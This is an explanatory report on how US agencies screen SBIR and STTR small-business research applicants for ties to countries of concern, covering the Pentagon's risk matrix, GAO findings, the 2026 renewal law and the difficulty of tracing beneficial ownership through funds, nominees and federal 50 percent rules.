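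Next, the component considering the award compared the form with the Air Force office's report to look for omissions. The memorandum required this second review only if the report showed signs of risk or the company wanted certain kinds of award, such as a Phase III contract or a Phase II award without a Phase I. Suppose a first-time Phase I applicant truthfully reported a Chinese subsidiary that the Air Force office had missed. Read literally, the minimum standards did not require a security review of that answer, though a component could choose to do one.

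If a company appeared to be under foreign ownership, control or influence, the component referred it to a counterintelligence organization. In the Air Force this was the Office of Special Investigations, which, according to AFWERX, examined only selected high-risk companies. (The memorandum assigned foreign-influence assessments for proposals worth $5 million or more to a separate defense agency, once that agency's program was ready.)

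Finally, a risk mitigation board considered every company with a rating of medium or worse. Its members included a technical expert, a contracting officer, a security specialist and, if there had been a counterintelligence review, someone from counterintelligence. The board looked for ways to reduce the risk and made a recommendation to the official who chose the winners. If it recommended rejection, it had to write an unclassified explanation with enough detail for the company to address the problem.

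### The risk matrix

Reviewers rated companies on five factors. The table gives the main reasons for each rating, leaving out some less common ones.

| Factor | Very high risk | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent programs | Participation since August 9, 2022, in a foreign program with harmful terms | Participation between October 10, 2019, and August 9, 2022 | Participation before October 10, 2019 |
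| Ownership and control | None | Undisclosed ties to a country of concern that interfere with the work, raise conflict-of-interest concerns or threaten national security | Disclosed ties that raise conflict-of-interest concerns or duplicate Pentagon-funded work |
| Patents and technology transfer | A patent from US-funded research, filed in a country of concern before the United States | An undisclosed sale or license of technology to a country of concern in the past five years | The same sale or license, disclosed |
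| Financial obligations | Significant undisclosed debts or other financial ties to a country of concern | The same ties, disclosed | Certain kinds of dependence on a supplier from a country of concern |
| Affiliations | A disclosed affiliation in a country of concern, held by someone with significant influence over the company | None | A covered individual's publication since October 10, 2019, with a coauthor from an organization on certain US government lists |

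A "prohibited" category ranked above these ratings and included companies that met the two-part bar and people still active in malign talent programs after August 9, 2024. The worst finding on any factor set the company's overall rating, so a company with one high rating and four low ones was high risk, as was a company with five high ratings.

The memorandum suggested mitigation for proposals rated medium risk, recommended it for high risk and required it for very high risk. If mitigation was impossible for a very high-risk proposal, the Pentagon component had to reject it. The memorandum also warned against rejecting a company solely because of coauthorship.

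Disclosing ownership, debts or technology sales could lower a company's risk rating by one level. Disclosing affiliations made less difference. A company whose chief executive held a post at a Chinese state university was still rated very high risk, even if the executive reported it.

### One applicant, two forms

Pellworth Acoustics, a hypothetical company, makes underwater microphones and wants a $1 million Phase II award. It has a subsidiary in Qingdao that repairs its commercial fish finders, and it owes $800,000 to a Chinese bank. It has no other ties to China.

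In the first version, Pellworth discloses everything, reporting the subsidiary under questions 2 and 7 and the loan under question 3. The Air Force office also finds the subsidiary, so the component reviews the company. The subsidiary is a listed tie under the statute, but the loan is not. The component finds that the repair business does not interfere with the project or meet any of the other conditions, so the bar doesn't apply.

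The matrix is less clear about the subsidiary. A low rating on ownership requires that the company have no subsidiary in a country of concern. A medium rating requires a conflict-of-interest concern or duplicated work, either of which, combined with a subsidiary in China, would also trigger the statutory bar. A harmless, disclosed subsidiary fits neither rating, and a cautious reviewer would probably choose medium. If the reviewer considers the disclosed loan "significant," a term the memorandum doesn't define, the loan is a high risk and the choice doesn't affect the overall result. The board might recommend that Pellworth replace the loan with one from an American bank, and the company could still win the award.

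In the second version, Pellworth answers "no" to all three questions. The Air Force office finds the subsidiary in a Chinese company register and the loan in a commercial database. The subsidiary is the same harmless repair business, but Pellworth did not disclose it, so the statute now forbids the award.

| Test | Both ties disclosed | Both ties concealed, then found |
|---|---|---|
| Statute: listed tie | Yes, the subsidiary | Yes, the subsidiary |
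| Statute: further condition | None | Failure to disclose |
| Matrix: ownership | Probably medium | Prohibited |
| Matrix: financial obligations | High | Very high |
| Overall result | High risk, but an award is possible | No award |

If Pellworth had disclosed the subsidiary and hidden only the loan, the bar would not have applied. The company would have received a very high risk rating, and the component would have had to find a way to reduce the risk or reject the proposal.

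All of this assumes that reviewers find what Pellworth hides. If they miss both ties, the company looks low risk on every factor and gets its award without further security review. Suppose that 40 percent of applicants who disclose such ties lose their awards because of them. An applicant then has a better chance of winning by hiding its ties whenever reviewers catch fewer than 40 percent of those who do so. Below that rate, only the threat of repayment and prosecution gives a dishonest applicant a reason to tell the truth.

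### A real applicant: Kayhan Space

Kayhan Space, a Colorado company whose software helps spacecraft avoid collisions, applied for an Air Force award in September 2023. The Air Force tentatively selected the company, then rejected it after a security review. According to National Law Review's *National Security Concerns Can Bar SBIR Awards* (2026), Kayhan's two founders moved from Iran to the United States in 2005 and 2006 and later became citizens. Both had studied at a Tehran university that the Air Force linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and one had worked for a company owned by an Iranian bank now under US sanctions. Kayhan listed neither connection on its disclosure form. The Air Force rated it high risk on ownership and very high risk on affiliations.

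Kayhan sued and lost in 2026. It argued that such old connections could not justify the rating and that the matrix did not count attending a university as an affiliation. The court replied that the Act set no time limit and that the matrix was only a minimum, so the Air Force could be stricter. It also noted that one founder had been a research and teaching assistant at the university as well as a student. The court found that Kayhan had no right to respond to the security assessment before the Air Force decided.

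The form would not have made these risks obvious to the founders, because Question 8 is in the present tense and they had left Iran almost two decades before they applied. A company can answer every question accurately and still lose an award over something the form doesn't clearly cover.

### What the Pentagon's review left out

The largest omission was subcontractors. The memorandum limited the review, "until further notice," to the applicant and the key personnel named in its proposal. A company with no foreign ties could pass and then give part of the work to a laboratory with a Chinese owner. SBTC had warned in 2022 that the law was unclear about subcontractors and suggested that companies ask them the same questions.

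The same limit affected STTR projects. A review of NanoSonic and its key personnel, for example, might never have covered the student at its partner university.

The memorandum also set no routine for rechecking companies after an award. A new review could follow if a company applied for more money, but until then the Pentagon relied largely on the company to report changes.

Chinese money could also arrive through a third country. An applicant would have to report a loan from a lender in Singapore under question 3 if a Chinese state bank owned that lender. But the matrix's ratings for debt referred to lenders *in* a country of concern, so a reviewer who followed the wording closely could rate the loan as low risk.

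## How well has the screening worked?

Agencies' checks have uncovered foreign ties that applicants left off their disclosure forms. But nobody has measured how many ties the checks miss, and agencies have disagreed about what to do with the ones they find. Most of the evidence comes from four GAO reviews that the 2022 law called for.

### What the checks found

All 11 agencies had set up a screening program by the deadline of June 27, 2023, according to GAO's first review that November. By August 2024, every agency except the Environmental Protection Agency had identified at least one possible foreign risk. Most of these risks involved employees' affiliations or ownership in countries of concern. GAO's second review, from November 2024, describes individual cases, including these six:

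| Agency | What it learned | Did the applicant disclose it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | The company had patents filed with a university affiliated with the Chinese government, and significant funding from a Chinese venture capital firm. | Not the funding | No award |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The lead scientist had probably received money from a malign Chinese talent program. | No | No award |
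| National Science Foundation (NSF) | The lead scientist had raised significant investment from a firm in China, and the company had earned revenue through a Chinese subsidiary. | Not stated | No award, partly for other reasons |
| Agriculture | A key team member had failed to disclose foreign relationships as recently as 2020. | No | Award, after the company removed the person from the project |
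| NASA | The company had a small investment from a firm partly owned by a Chinese state aerospace and defense corporation. | Yes | Award, with extra monitoring |
| Education | A team member was educated in a country of concern but had no affiliation there in the past ten years. | Not stated | Award |

The Air Force and NIH cases are the clearest signs that the new system improves on the one the Pentagon's 2021 study criticized. An agency that trusted the applicant's account would probably have missed both ties. NASA's case shows why disclosure still matters. The Chinese state corporation owned part of a firm that owned part of the applicant. A reviewer could easily have missed this indirect link, but the applicant reported it.

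Agencies told GAO that they may treat concealment as a risk in itself. The Department of Homeland Security rejected an applicant for leaving out foreign affiliations, even though the project involved work meant to be shared internationally and the ties probably posed no danger. Rejecting applicants for this encourages others to be honest, but it doesn't protect any secrets.

Agencies have made different decisions about similar ties. The Department of Agriculture rejected one applicant with investors in China, while NASA funded the company with the indirect Chinese investor. The Department of Education looked back ten years, while the Air Force rejected Kayhan Space over connections almost two decades old. The details may justify these differences. NASA's applicant had disclosed a small stake, and the Air Force linked the university that Kayhan's founders attended to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

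Agencies also differ in how willing they are to manage a risk. Air Force officials told GAO that they usually reject risky applicants because visiting a company, auditing it and tracking its reports would take too much staff time. They also worried that a large amount of protected information could be exposed if these measures failed. A company with a modest foreign tie may therefore have a better chance at NASA than at the Air Force.

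The checks have also slowed awards. All 11 agencies said the reviews made it harder to notify applicants on time. The Department of Energy, the Department of Education and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) needed waivers from SBA because they could not meet the 90-day limit, at least partly because of the new checks. Education met its deadlines the following year. Delays are hardest on companies with little cash, which are also the most likely to need another investor.

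### 28,000 proposals and 1,700 possible risks

GAO's latest review, published on November 19, 2026, found that five agencies performed due diligence on more than 28,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and identified more than 1,700 possible foreign risks. They also identified over 11,000 other risks, such as problems with cybersecurity or patents. The five agencies were the Air Force, the Department of Energy, NIH, NASA and NSF, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research*.

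The share of proposals with a foreign risk could be lower or higher than the roughly 6 percent found by dividing 1,700 risks by 28,000 proposals. It could be lower because one proposal can have several risks. Pellworth Acoustics, the hypothetical microphone maker, has both a Chinese subsidiary and a Chinese loan, which could count as two. If flagged proposals had three risks on average, agencies would have flagged about 570 proposals, or 2 percent. The share could be higher if agencies recorded a company's tie only once when the company had submitted many proposals.

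These are also only possible risks. Neither of GAO's two examples, the researcher with a professorship in China and the company with an undisclosed business entity abroad, shows that any technology reached a foreign government.

The total of 28,000 probably combines quick checks with thorough ones. According to GAO's third review, from January 2026, the Air Force reads every applicant's disclosure form but investigates further only if the proposal passes a technical evaluation. It received more than 10,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and awarded over 1,700 contracts. Between March 2023 and June 2025, it referred 321 proposals, fewer than 12 a month, to its Office of Special Investigations for counterintelligence reasons. One of these proposals came from a Phase II applicant with business relationships in a country of concern.

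### Which best practices the agencies follow

In its January 2026 review, GAO compared the agencies' procedures with the 12 best practices that SBA issued in 2023. If an agency had several SBIR offices, GAO examined the one that made the most awards, so the Pentagon's results cover only the Air Force. The table shows how many of the 11 agencies had fully adopted each practice by August 2025.

| Best practice | Agencies |
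|---|---|
| Use the standard disclosure form | 11 |
| Check several sources of information | 11 |
| Give priority to proposals with merit | 11 |
| Check every new award | 10 |
| Measure costs, delays and outcomes | 10 |
| Encourage security training | 10 |
| Align cybersecurity checks with federal standards | 9 |
| Document a risk-based process | 8 |
| Explain that disclosure does not mean denial | 7 |
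| Define who counts as a covered individual | 6 |
| Simplify the reporting of changes, with updates due within 30 days | 3 |
| Refer serious findings to enforcement authorities | 3 (GAO did not rate the other 8) |

Only three of the 12 practices had been adopted by every agency, but that count understates overall adoption because a single agency's failure excludes a practice. Leaving out referrals, the 11 agencies had fully adopted 79 percent of the practices (96 of 121, counting 11 practices at each agency). GAO made 26 recommendations, including seven to NSF and one to SBA. NIH, which had adopted all 11 practices on which GAO rated it, was the only one of the 11 agencies to receive none.

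The most basic problem was at NSF, which could not easily show whether it had checked every award. Some staff collected disclosure forms through a web portal, while others used email or the internal grants system. GAO looked at a snapshot of that system and found no record of how staff had assessed each risk or what they had concluded. NSF officials replied that they used several procedures to make sure the checks happened and didn't need a single master document.

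Eight agencies had not told companies to report changes within 30 days. The 2022 law requires companies to report changes during an award, but without a deadline a company could wait months to report a new Chinese investor, who might by then have seen the research. This is one of the easiest gaps to close, since an agency only has to add a sentence to its award terms.

Unclear definitions can put honest applicants at risk of disqualification. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency said they treated all of a company's employees as covered individuals, but neither the agency's policies nor its instructions to applicants said so. The Department of Agriculture counted subcontractors as covered individuals, but its definition didn't mention them. An applicant could therefore leave out someone whose ties the agency wanted to know about.

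The Department of Homeland Security and NSF objected to telling applicants that disclosing a foreign tie does not mean their application will be denied. Homeland Security said this would be inaccurate because some disclosed facts could disqualify an applicant, while NSF considered it redundant. GAO replied that the message was only that a foreign tie does not disqualify an applicant by itself. Both agencies still accepted GAO's recommendation to communicate it.

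The Air Force, NASA and NSF had referred cases to enforcement authorities. NSF, for example, asked its inspector general about an applicant that had a US zip code but sent emails from a foreign address. The other eight agencies said that no risk had been serious enough for a referral as of July 2025. One of them, NIH, had rejected the applicant whose lead scientist had probably received undisclosed money from a malign talent program. NIH may have had too little evidence to take that case further.

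GAO's ratings describe how agencies organize their work. That affects how well agencies find foreign ties, but the ratings don't measure how well they find them. An agency could follow all 12 practices and still miss half of the ties that applicants conceal.

### Why denial rates differ so much

In an October 2025 letter to the Pentagon, released by the Office of Senator Joni Ernst (2025), Ernst and Representative John Moolenaar complained of "wildly inconsistent results." The Pentagon had denied 152 (29 percent) of its 522 applications flagged for a foreign risk in 2023 and 2024 because of that risk. Some agencies denied all flagged applicants, while others denied less than 1 percent. It is unclear whether "agencies" in the letter means offices within the Pentagon or all the agencies that make SBIR awards.

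Some of the other 370 flagged applications may have failed on technical merit, as most SBIR proposals do. Others may have won awards with conditions that reduced the risk. Ernst (2024) had asked the agencies how many flagged applicants received awards, with or without such conditions, but the October letter gives only the number of denials. The letter therefore doesn't show how many companies with a serious, unmanaged foreign risk received money.

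Denial rates can also differ because agencies count different things as a flag. Suppose two agencies each receive 100 proposals with a minor foreign tie and one with a serious tie. The first agency flags only the serious case and rejects it, for a denial rate of 100 percent. The second flags all 101 and rejects only the serious one, for a rate of just under 1 percent. Both agencies make the same decisions, but their denial rates are as far apart as the ones in the letter.

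The letter's other finding is harder to explain away. Ernst and Moolenaar wrote that one Pentagon component had rated applicants "high-risk" while another rated applicants with exactly the same background "low-risk," which led to different award decisions. Differences between projects could justify some of these differences in ratings, but not all of them. A foreign customer may create a conflict of interest for a project on missile guidance but not for one on water filters. A Chinese venture capital investment, however, is the same foreign tie whether the company applies to the Navy or the Army.

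The Pentagon largely accepted the criticism. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote to Ernst in September 2025 in response to the Senate committee's report on the program's largest winners. He agreed that "standardizing the definition of foreign risk would mitigate the discrepancies," according to *Pentagon Agrees with Ernst Effort to Safeguard Innovation from China*, published by Senator Joni Ernst's office. The quoted passage describes varying decisions about a single company as "confusing to the defense industrial base," but does not address whether the stricter or the more lenient decisions were right.

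Timing probably explains some of the variation. The Pentagon issued its common risk matrix in May 2024, after most of the period covered by the figures, so the figures can't show whether the matrix made decisions more consistent. A direct test would give several components the same applications and compare their ratings.

Ernst and Moolenaar also argue that the matrix is too lenient, because it rates some employee affiliations, past research ties and links to sister companies as low or medium risk. This complaint is separate from inconsistency, since every component could apply the same lenient standard. To support their wider case, they cite about 1,400 research papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese entities. Those papers came from fundamental research grants, which have their own risk matrix, so they are not evidence about SBIR screening.

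### What changed in 2026

The Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act, which renewed SBIR in April 2026, made the screening stricter. It added checks against government watchlists and widened the review of investors, technology licenses and joint ventures. It also provides for agencies to work with intelligence agencies on the checks and to tell rejected applicants why.

The most important change is that an agency must now deny an award to a company with a listed tie to a country of concern, even if it finds no specific problem with that tie. Pellworth's harmless repair subsidiary in Qingdao therefore disqualifies the company, even if Pellworth discloses it.

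Mandatory denial should make decisions more consistent, because two agencies that find the same Chinese subsidiary must now both reject the applicant. It will probably also raise denial rates, but neither result would mean that agencies had become better at finding ties. A company that discloses a listed tie is now certain to be rejected, so its only reason to disclose is the risk of being caught and punished. This makes the Department of Homeland Security's objection to the "disclosure does not mean denial" message much stronger than it was when GAO recommended that message, less than three months before the law passed.

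At the Pentagon, a new Foreign Risk Evaluation program has replaced the 2024 due diligence program. The older program aimed to "mitigate security risks" when companies with ties to countries of concern applied, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Establishes SBIR/STTR Due Diligence Policy and Implementation Guidance*. The new program has less room to do this because it must apply the 2026 law. For a listed tie, reviewers now consider only whether the tie exists, whereas under the 2024 criteria they also considered what harm it might do. They still need to use judgment about ties that don't trigger the law's bar, such as a small foreign investment.

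Watchlist checks are quick, but they work only if reviewers can match an applicant's foreign partner to the right entry. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Strengthening Interagency Collaboration to Prevent Foreign Interference in R&D Funding*, GAO has found that government-wide databases lack common identifying information, which makes it harder to match foreign entities of concern with organizations that receive federal money. For example, if a watchlist includes a Chinese company but the applicant lists only the English name of its subsidiary, a simple search may find nothing.

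Closer work with intelligence agencies addresses another weakness. In 2024, GAO found that only six of the 11 agencies used counterintelligence analysis in their reviews, and three of those six had no written procedure for requesting it or sharing the results. At the Department of Homeland Security, the counterintelligence office said that SBIR staff needed top secret clearances to use its information, while the SBIR office said it had not needed the clearances so far. The Department of Agriculture had tried using support from other offices in the department but stopped because the information did not affect its decisions. A legal duty to cooperate won't help much if the people who choose the winners cannot read the intelligence or don't find it useful.

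Telling rejected companies why they failed could help honest applicants correct mistakes or end a harmless relationship before they apply again. Kayhan Space wanted a chance to respond before the Air Force decided, which such an explanation would not necessarily have provided. A detailed explanation could also show a dishonest company which record exposed it, so agencies have some reason to be vague.

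### Missed ties, prevented transfers and deterred applicants

Agencies can count only the foreign ties they find, so a drop in flags could mean that fewer risky companies are applying or that applicants have become better at hiding their ties.

The Pentagon could roughly estimate the screening's detection rate from its own records. Under the 2024 procedure, the Air Force office that searched public and commercial sources did not see applicants' disclosure forms, so its results can be compared with what applicants reported. If, for example, applicants disclosed 200 Chinese subsidiaries and the office independently found 150 of them, its detection rate for disclosed subsidiaries would be 75 percent. The rate for hidden ones would probably be lower, since companies that want to conceal a subsidiary may also keep it out of public records. Still, the estimate would be more informative than a count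 of flags.

It is even harder to measure how many technology transfers the screening has prevented. A rejected company keeps its technology and may turn to a foreign investor, as the Pentagon warned in 2022. Some rejected companies would never have transferred any technology. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to follow rejected companies for years and compare them with similar companies that received awards.

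Screening also cannot prevent every kind of loss. In its 2023 review, GAO described a former SBIR company that suffered economic damage when a Chinese firm paid an employee of one of the company's subsidiaries to steal source code for wind energy technology. No disclosure form could have revealed the bribe before it was offered. Monitoring the employee's access to the code might have helped, but that is separate from vetting applicants.

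The screening data do not include companies that decide not to apply. A founder might be put off by the paperwork or the risk of having to repay an award. A scientist with former colleagues in China might expect unfair treatment. GAO has examined safeguards against discrimination in research security reviews after some stakeholders raised concerns about how agencies reviewed grants, though that work was not specific to SBIR. A drop in applications would not by itself show that the checks deter people, especially since the program made no new awards for more than six months in 2025 and 2026. A survey of eligible companies that chose not to apply would be better evidence, particularly if it asked whether they had foreign ties and what they expected to happen if they disclosed them.

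## Why is it hard to establish who owns a company?

GAO's *Defense Procurement* (2019), a review of ownership among Pentagon contractors, found that the United States has no national registry of company owners. It also cited a 2014 survey by state officials, which found that very few states asked for owners' names when a company was formed or filed its regular reports. Companies listed on a stock exchange are easier to check, because anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of their voting shares must report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most SBIR companies are private, so a reviewer usually has to start with what the applicant discloses.

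### Tracing one investor

Suppose a reviewer tries to find out who invested in a foreign fund that owns 10 percent of Quillback Sensors, the hypothetical maker of infrared detectors. Quillback's founder doesn't know who the fund's investors are.

The fund is a partnership registered on a Caribbean island. Its public registry entry names the firm that manages it but not the investors. Funds commonly promise their investors confidentiality, often for ordinary business reasons. The manager decides how to vote the Quillback shares, so an investor who supplied most of the money may have no say. But that investor may have a private agreement with the manager that grants extra information or a veto. The reviewer can't tell whether the investor has such rights without seeing the contract.

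Suppose the manager cooperates and names the fund's largest investor, which is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or fund set up to hold a single investment. Investors routinely use SPVs to pool money, including for shares in AI companies, but one SPV on a list of investors can represent dozens of people. The reviewer now needs the SPV's own list of shareholders, which leads to a holding company in another country.

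GAO points out that each added layer of ownership makes a company's owner harder to identify. If a reviewer has an 80 percent chance of identifying the owner at each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of identifying the owner at all four layers of a four-layer structure is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Each additional country also has its own records. Many registers accept company filings without checking them, and some are closed to outsiders. The European Union required its members to open their ownership registers to the general public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in 2022 on privacy grounds.

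The holding company's register entry finally names a person, but that person may be a nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf. Nominees are legal in many countries, and some law firms and company-formation agents provide them for a fee. The entry is correct, because the nominee is the legal shareholder, but someone else receives the profits and makes the decisions, and that person's name appears only in a private contract. A reviewer might become suspicious of a person who holds shares in 300 unrelated companies, but the real owner's cousin who holds shares in only one would look like any other owner.

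Even a complete and accurate list of shareholders may not show who controls a company. Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, have used contracts to raise foreign money for businesses in which Chinese law restricts foreign shareholding. Chinese citizens or companies hold the shares of the operating business, while the contracts let an offshore company, in which foreigners can invest, receive the profits and control the business. Alibaba describes these contracts in its securities filings, but a private company could have similar ones without disclosing them.

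### One organization, several names

Reviewers also have to recognize which owners are worrying. Stoff's example of a misleading English web page is that of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, which lists eight of its nine laboratories only in Chinese. At least two of those eight probably do defense research. The ninth has two official Chinese names, one of which contains the word "defense," and an English name that doesn't. Stoff suspects deliberate concealment. Neglect of the English website could also explain the eight missing laboratories, but it is a weaker explanation for the ninth's civilian-sounding English name.

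Subsidiaries cause a similar problem. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense conglomerate, reported in 2021 that it had more than 700 subordinate companies and institutions. Only about two dozen of them were on the Commerce Department's Entity List when Stoff testified in 2022. Exporters need a license to supply certain American goods to the foreign organizations on that list. Stoff also found five semiconductor and microelectronics companies in which CETC held a majority stake. None was on the list or had "CETC" in its name, so an exporter would not have found them by checking the list or searching for "CETC".

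Sometimes the name is incomplete. Between 2014 and 2019, two American universities reported 16 contracts, worth about $4.2 million in total, with "Beijing Inst of Aeronautical Materia." This is the Beijing Institute of Aeronautical Materials, which belongs to a state-owned maker of military aircraft and is on the Entity List. A computer search for an exact match would miss the incomplete name, although a person who knows the field would recognize it at once.

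Many records don't include a name to check. US universities must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more to the Department of Education. Stoff examined the public records from mid-2020 to October 2021 and found 4,479 entries that listed China as the source of the money. Only 129 of them, about 3 percent, identified the organization. In 4,202 entries, the university answered "N/A or No" when asked whether the source was a foreign government. Stoff doubts many of those answers because nearly all Chinese universities are state-run. Some of the sources may have been private companies, but outsiders can't check without their names.

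Public records can still reveal a lot to people who prepare for the search. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, had collected 79 million corporate records by 2021, according to Jason Arterburn's slides in *Science & Security* (2021), a presentation for COGR, an association of research universities. Its analysts looked at 20,000 companies in which 79 Chinese universities had invested and found dozens of joint ventures between 20 of the universities and seven defense conglomerates.

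C4ADS worked down from known organizations to the companies they owned, but an SBIR reviewer has to work up from an unfamiliar company to an unknown owner. A map of military-linked holdings would make that much easier, but a single SBIR office can't be expected to build one, and the map would omit any stake that a nominee holds.

### What a percentage counts

Once a reviewer knows who the owners are, a rule has to determine which stakes matter. Most rules use an ownership threshold, the percentage at which they start to apply. The result depends on how the rule treats indirect stakes.

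Suppose that company A owns 60 percent of company B, and B owns 60 percent of company C. Multiplying the stakes gives A 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of C. This is A's share of C's profits, assuming that both companies pass on all their profits. But A can outvote everyone else at B, and B can outvote everyone else at C, so A can usually decide what C does. A 50 percent rule based on multiplication would ignore A's interest in C, while one that follows majority links would count C as A's company. The two methods can differ even more:

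| Chain of ownership | A's stake by multiplication | Does A own the last company, if the rule follows every link of 50 percent or more? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C | 36% | Yes |
| A owns 50% of B, B owns 50% of C, and C owns 50% of D | 12.5% | Yes |
| A owns 49% of B, and B owns 100% of C | 49% | No |

Following the links identifies a 12.5 percent interest but misses one of 49 percent. This makes some sense for finding out who controls a company, but the 49 percent interest matters more if the aim is to keep profits away from A.

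Rules also differ on whether to add up the stakes of different people. If two sanctioned businesspeople each own 25 percent of a company, neither reaches a 50 percent threshold alone, but together they do. Adding their stakes is reasonable if the government wants to deprive both of income, even if they have never met. The combined stake is weaker evidence of control, because the two may vote against each other.

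Lower thresholds also have gaps. If five people each own 20 percent of a company, it has no owners to report under a rule that covers those with at least 25 percent, even though all five could be officials of the same foreign ministry. Lawmakers often also require companies to report anyone who has substantial control, but a company may name its chief executive, who might own nothing and take instructions from the five owners.

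A shareholder can also control a company with a stake just below the threshold. Suppose one investor owns 49 percent and 51 others own 1 percent each. If every share has one vote and a simple majority of votes cast decides, the large investor loses only when at least 50 of the 51 small shareholders vote against it. That almost never happens, so the investor can choose the board even though it does not own the company under a 50 percent rule.

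The ownership threshold greatly affects how many companies a rule covers. Stoff cites Arterburn's finding on the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of seven Chinese universities with especially close ties to the defense industry. The university had direct or indirect interests in about 1,000 companies in China but owned 50 percent or more of only about 50. A 50 percent rule would miss about 95 percent of these holdings, unless other restricted owners also held shares in the companies. Neither number measures how many companies the university influences. Some of the 1,000 stakes may be tiny holdings through a fund, while others may come with a board seat or a laboratory staffed by the university's researchers.

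### Two federal rules at 50 percent

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces US sanctions. When it "blocks" a person or organization, it freezes their property in the United States, and Americans generally may not do business with them. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities* (2014) extends these restrictions to any company in which blocked people or organizations together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company isn't on a sanctions list.

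OFAC follows ownership links instead of multiplying stakes. If blocked persons own less than 50 percent of a company, that company's stakes in other companies don't count as blocked ownership, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*. So a company isn't automatically blocked if a blocked person controls it with a 45 percent stake. OFAC advises Americans to be cautious with such companies because it may later add them to its sanctions list.

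Until September 2025, the Commerce Department's Entity List restrictions applied to a listed organization's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, unless Commerce listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary to buy American goods, and officials had to find that subsidiary and write another rule to restrict it. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for its Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule automatically extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed organizations together owned at least 50 percent.

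In one of the bureau's examples, two listed companies own 35 percent and 15 percent of a third company. Their stakes total 50 percent, so the third company becomes restricted. If it owns half of a fourth company, the restrictions apply there as well. Where the listed owners face different license requirements, the strictest apply, even if they come from the owner with the 15 percent stake.

| | Treasury's sanctions rule | Commerce's Affiliates Rule |
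|---|---|---|
| Effect at 50 percent | Americans generally may not deal with the company, and its US property is frozen | Exporters need a license on the strictest terms that apply to any listed owner |
| Significant stake below 50 percent | OFAC advises caution | The exporter must investigate further |
| A listed owner's exact stake is unknown | The 2014 guidance gives no specific instruction | The exporter must resolve the question, get a license or find an exception |
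| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |

The most useful part of Commerce's rule for designing ownership checks is its treatment of unknown stakes. An exporter who knew that a listed organization owned part of a customer, but not how much, could not assume that the stake was small. The exporter also had a duty to find out who owned the customer, and could be liable for an illegal shipment even after an honest mistake. This gave companies a strong reason to investigate, but a careful exporter could still be liable for missing an owner hidden by a private nominee contract, whom nobody outside the deal could have identified.

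The bureau expected the changes to its Entity List and its list of military buyers to produce about 205 more license applications a year. That seems low given that CETC has 700 subordinate bodies, but many of them may never buy American goods, and some exporters would drop a restricted customer instead of applying for a license.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and lasted six weeks. The White House agreed to suspend it for a year from November 10 as one of several concessions in trade talks with China, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The suspension applied to every country. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged it through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing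 room* (2026) linked the extension to the continuing trade truce. The rule will return after that date unless the government acts again. Until then, the automatic restrictions no longer apply to separate subsidiaries of listed organizations. The rule was in force too briefly to show whether it reduced evasion.

SBIR's ownership test handles uncertainty better than the Treasury and Commerce rules. It requires Americans to own more than half of the company, so a block of shares with an unknown owner doesn't help an applicant qualify. Under the Treasury and Commerce rules, a reviewer can't tell that the restrictions apply without connecting the company to a restricted owner, so a hidden owner may escape them. But SBIR's test covers only the majority stake and doesn't establish who owns the remaining 49 percent.

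### The US register of beneficial owners

A government register could save reviewers much of this work. Congress ordered one in the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. The Act required many companies to tell Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned at least 25 percent of them or substantially controlled them. The register was meant to help investigators identify the people behind shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business. The requirement applied to an estimated 32 million small businesses, including 230,000 farms, according to *Treasury narrows BOI rule to foreigners* (Clayton, 2026).

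Even the original register would have helped only partly with foreign ties. It exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States and more than $5 million in annual sales, so Quillback, with its 40 employees, might not have had to report. If it had reported, the 25 percent threshold would have left out the foreign fund. The register was also closed to the public, so an ordinary company could not use it to check a buyer. Law enforcement and national security agencies could request information, as could banks with a customer's consent. Companies supplied the information themselves, so a dishonest one could have named a nominee as its owner, though this would have been a crime and would have given investigators a person to question.

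Treasury has since ended the reporting duty for nearly all of these companies. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted American companies from reporting, along with the American owners of foreign ones. FinCEN made the change permanent in August 2026 and announced it would delete the information Americans had already submitted. According to Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, 99.9 percent of companies are now exempt. That would leave about 32,000 of the original 32 million still required to report.

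According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction still have to report their owners. The requirement depends on where the company was formed, so a Hong Kong company with an office in California may have to report its foreign owners, but a Delaware company with the same owners does not. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to find foreign ties, because a foreign investor can own an American company as easily as a foreign one.

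Foreign investment funds have to report even less. They report at most one person, a non-American with substantial control, according to the law firm McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*. That person would usually work at the firm that manages the fund. The register does not include the investors, whom Quillback's reviewer was looking for.

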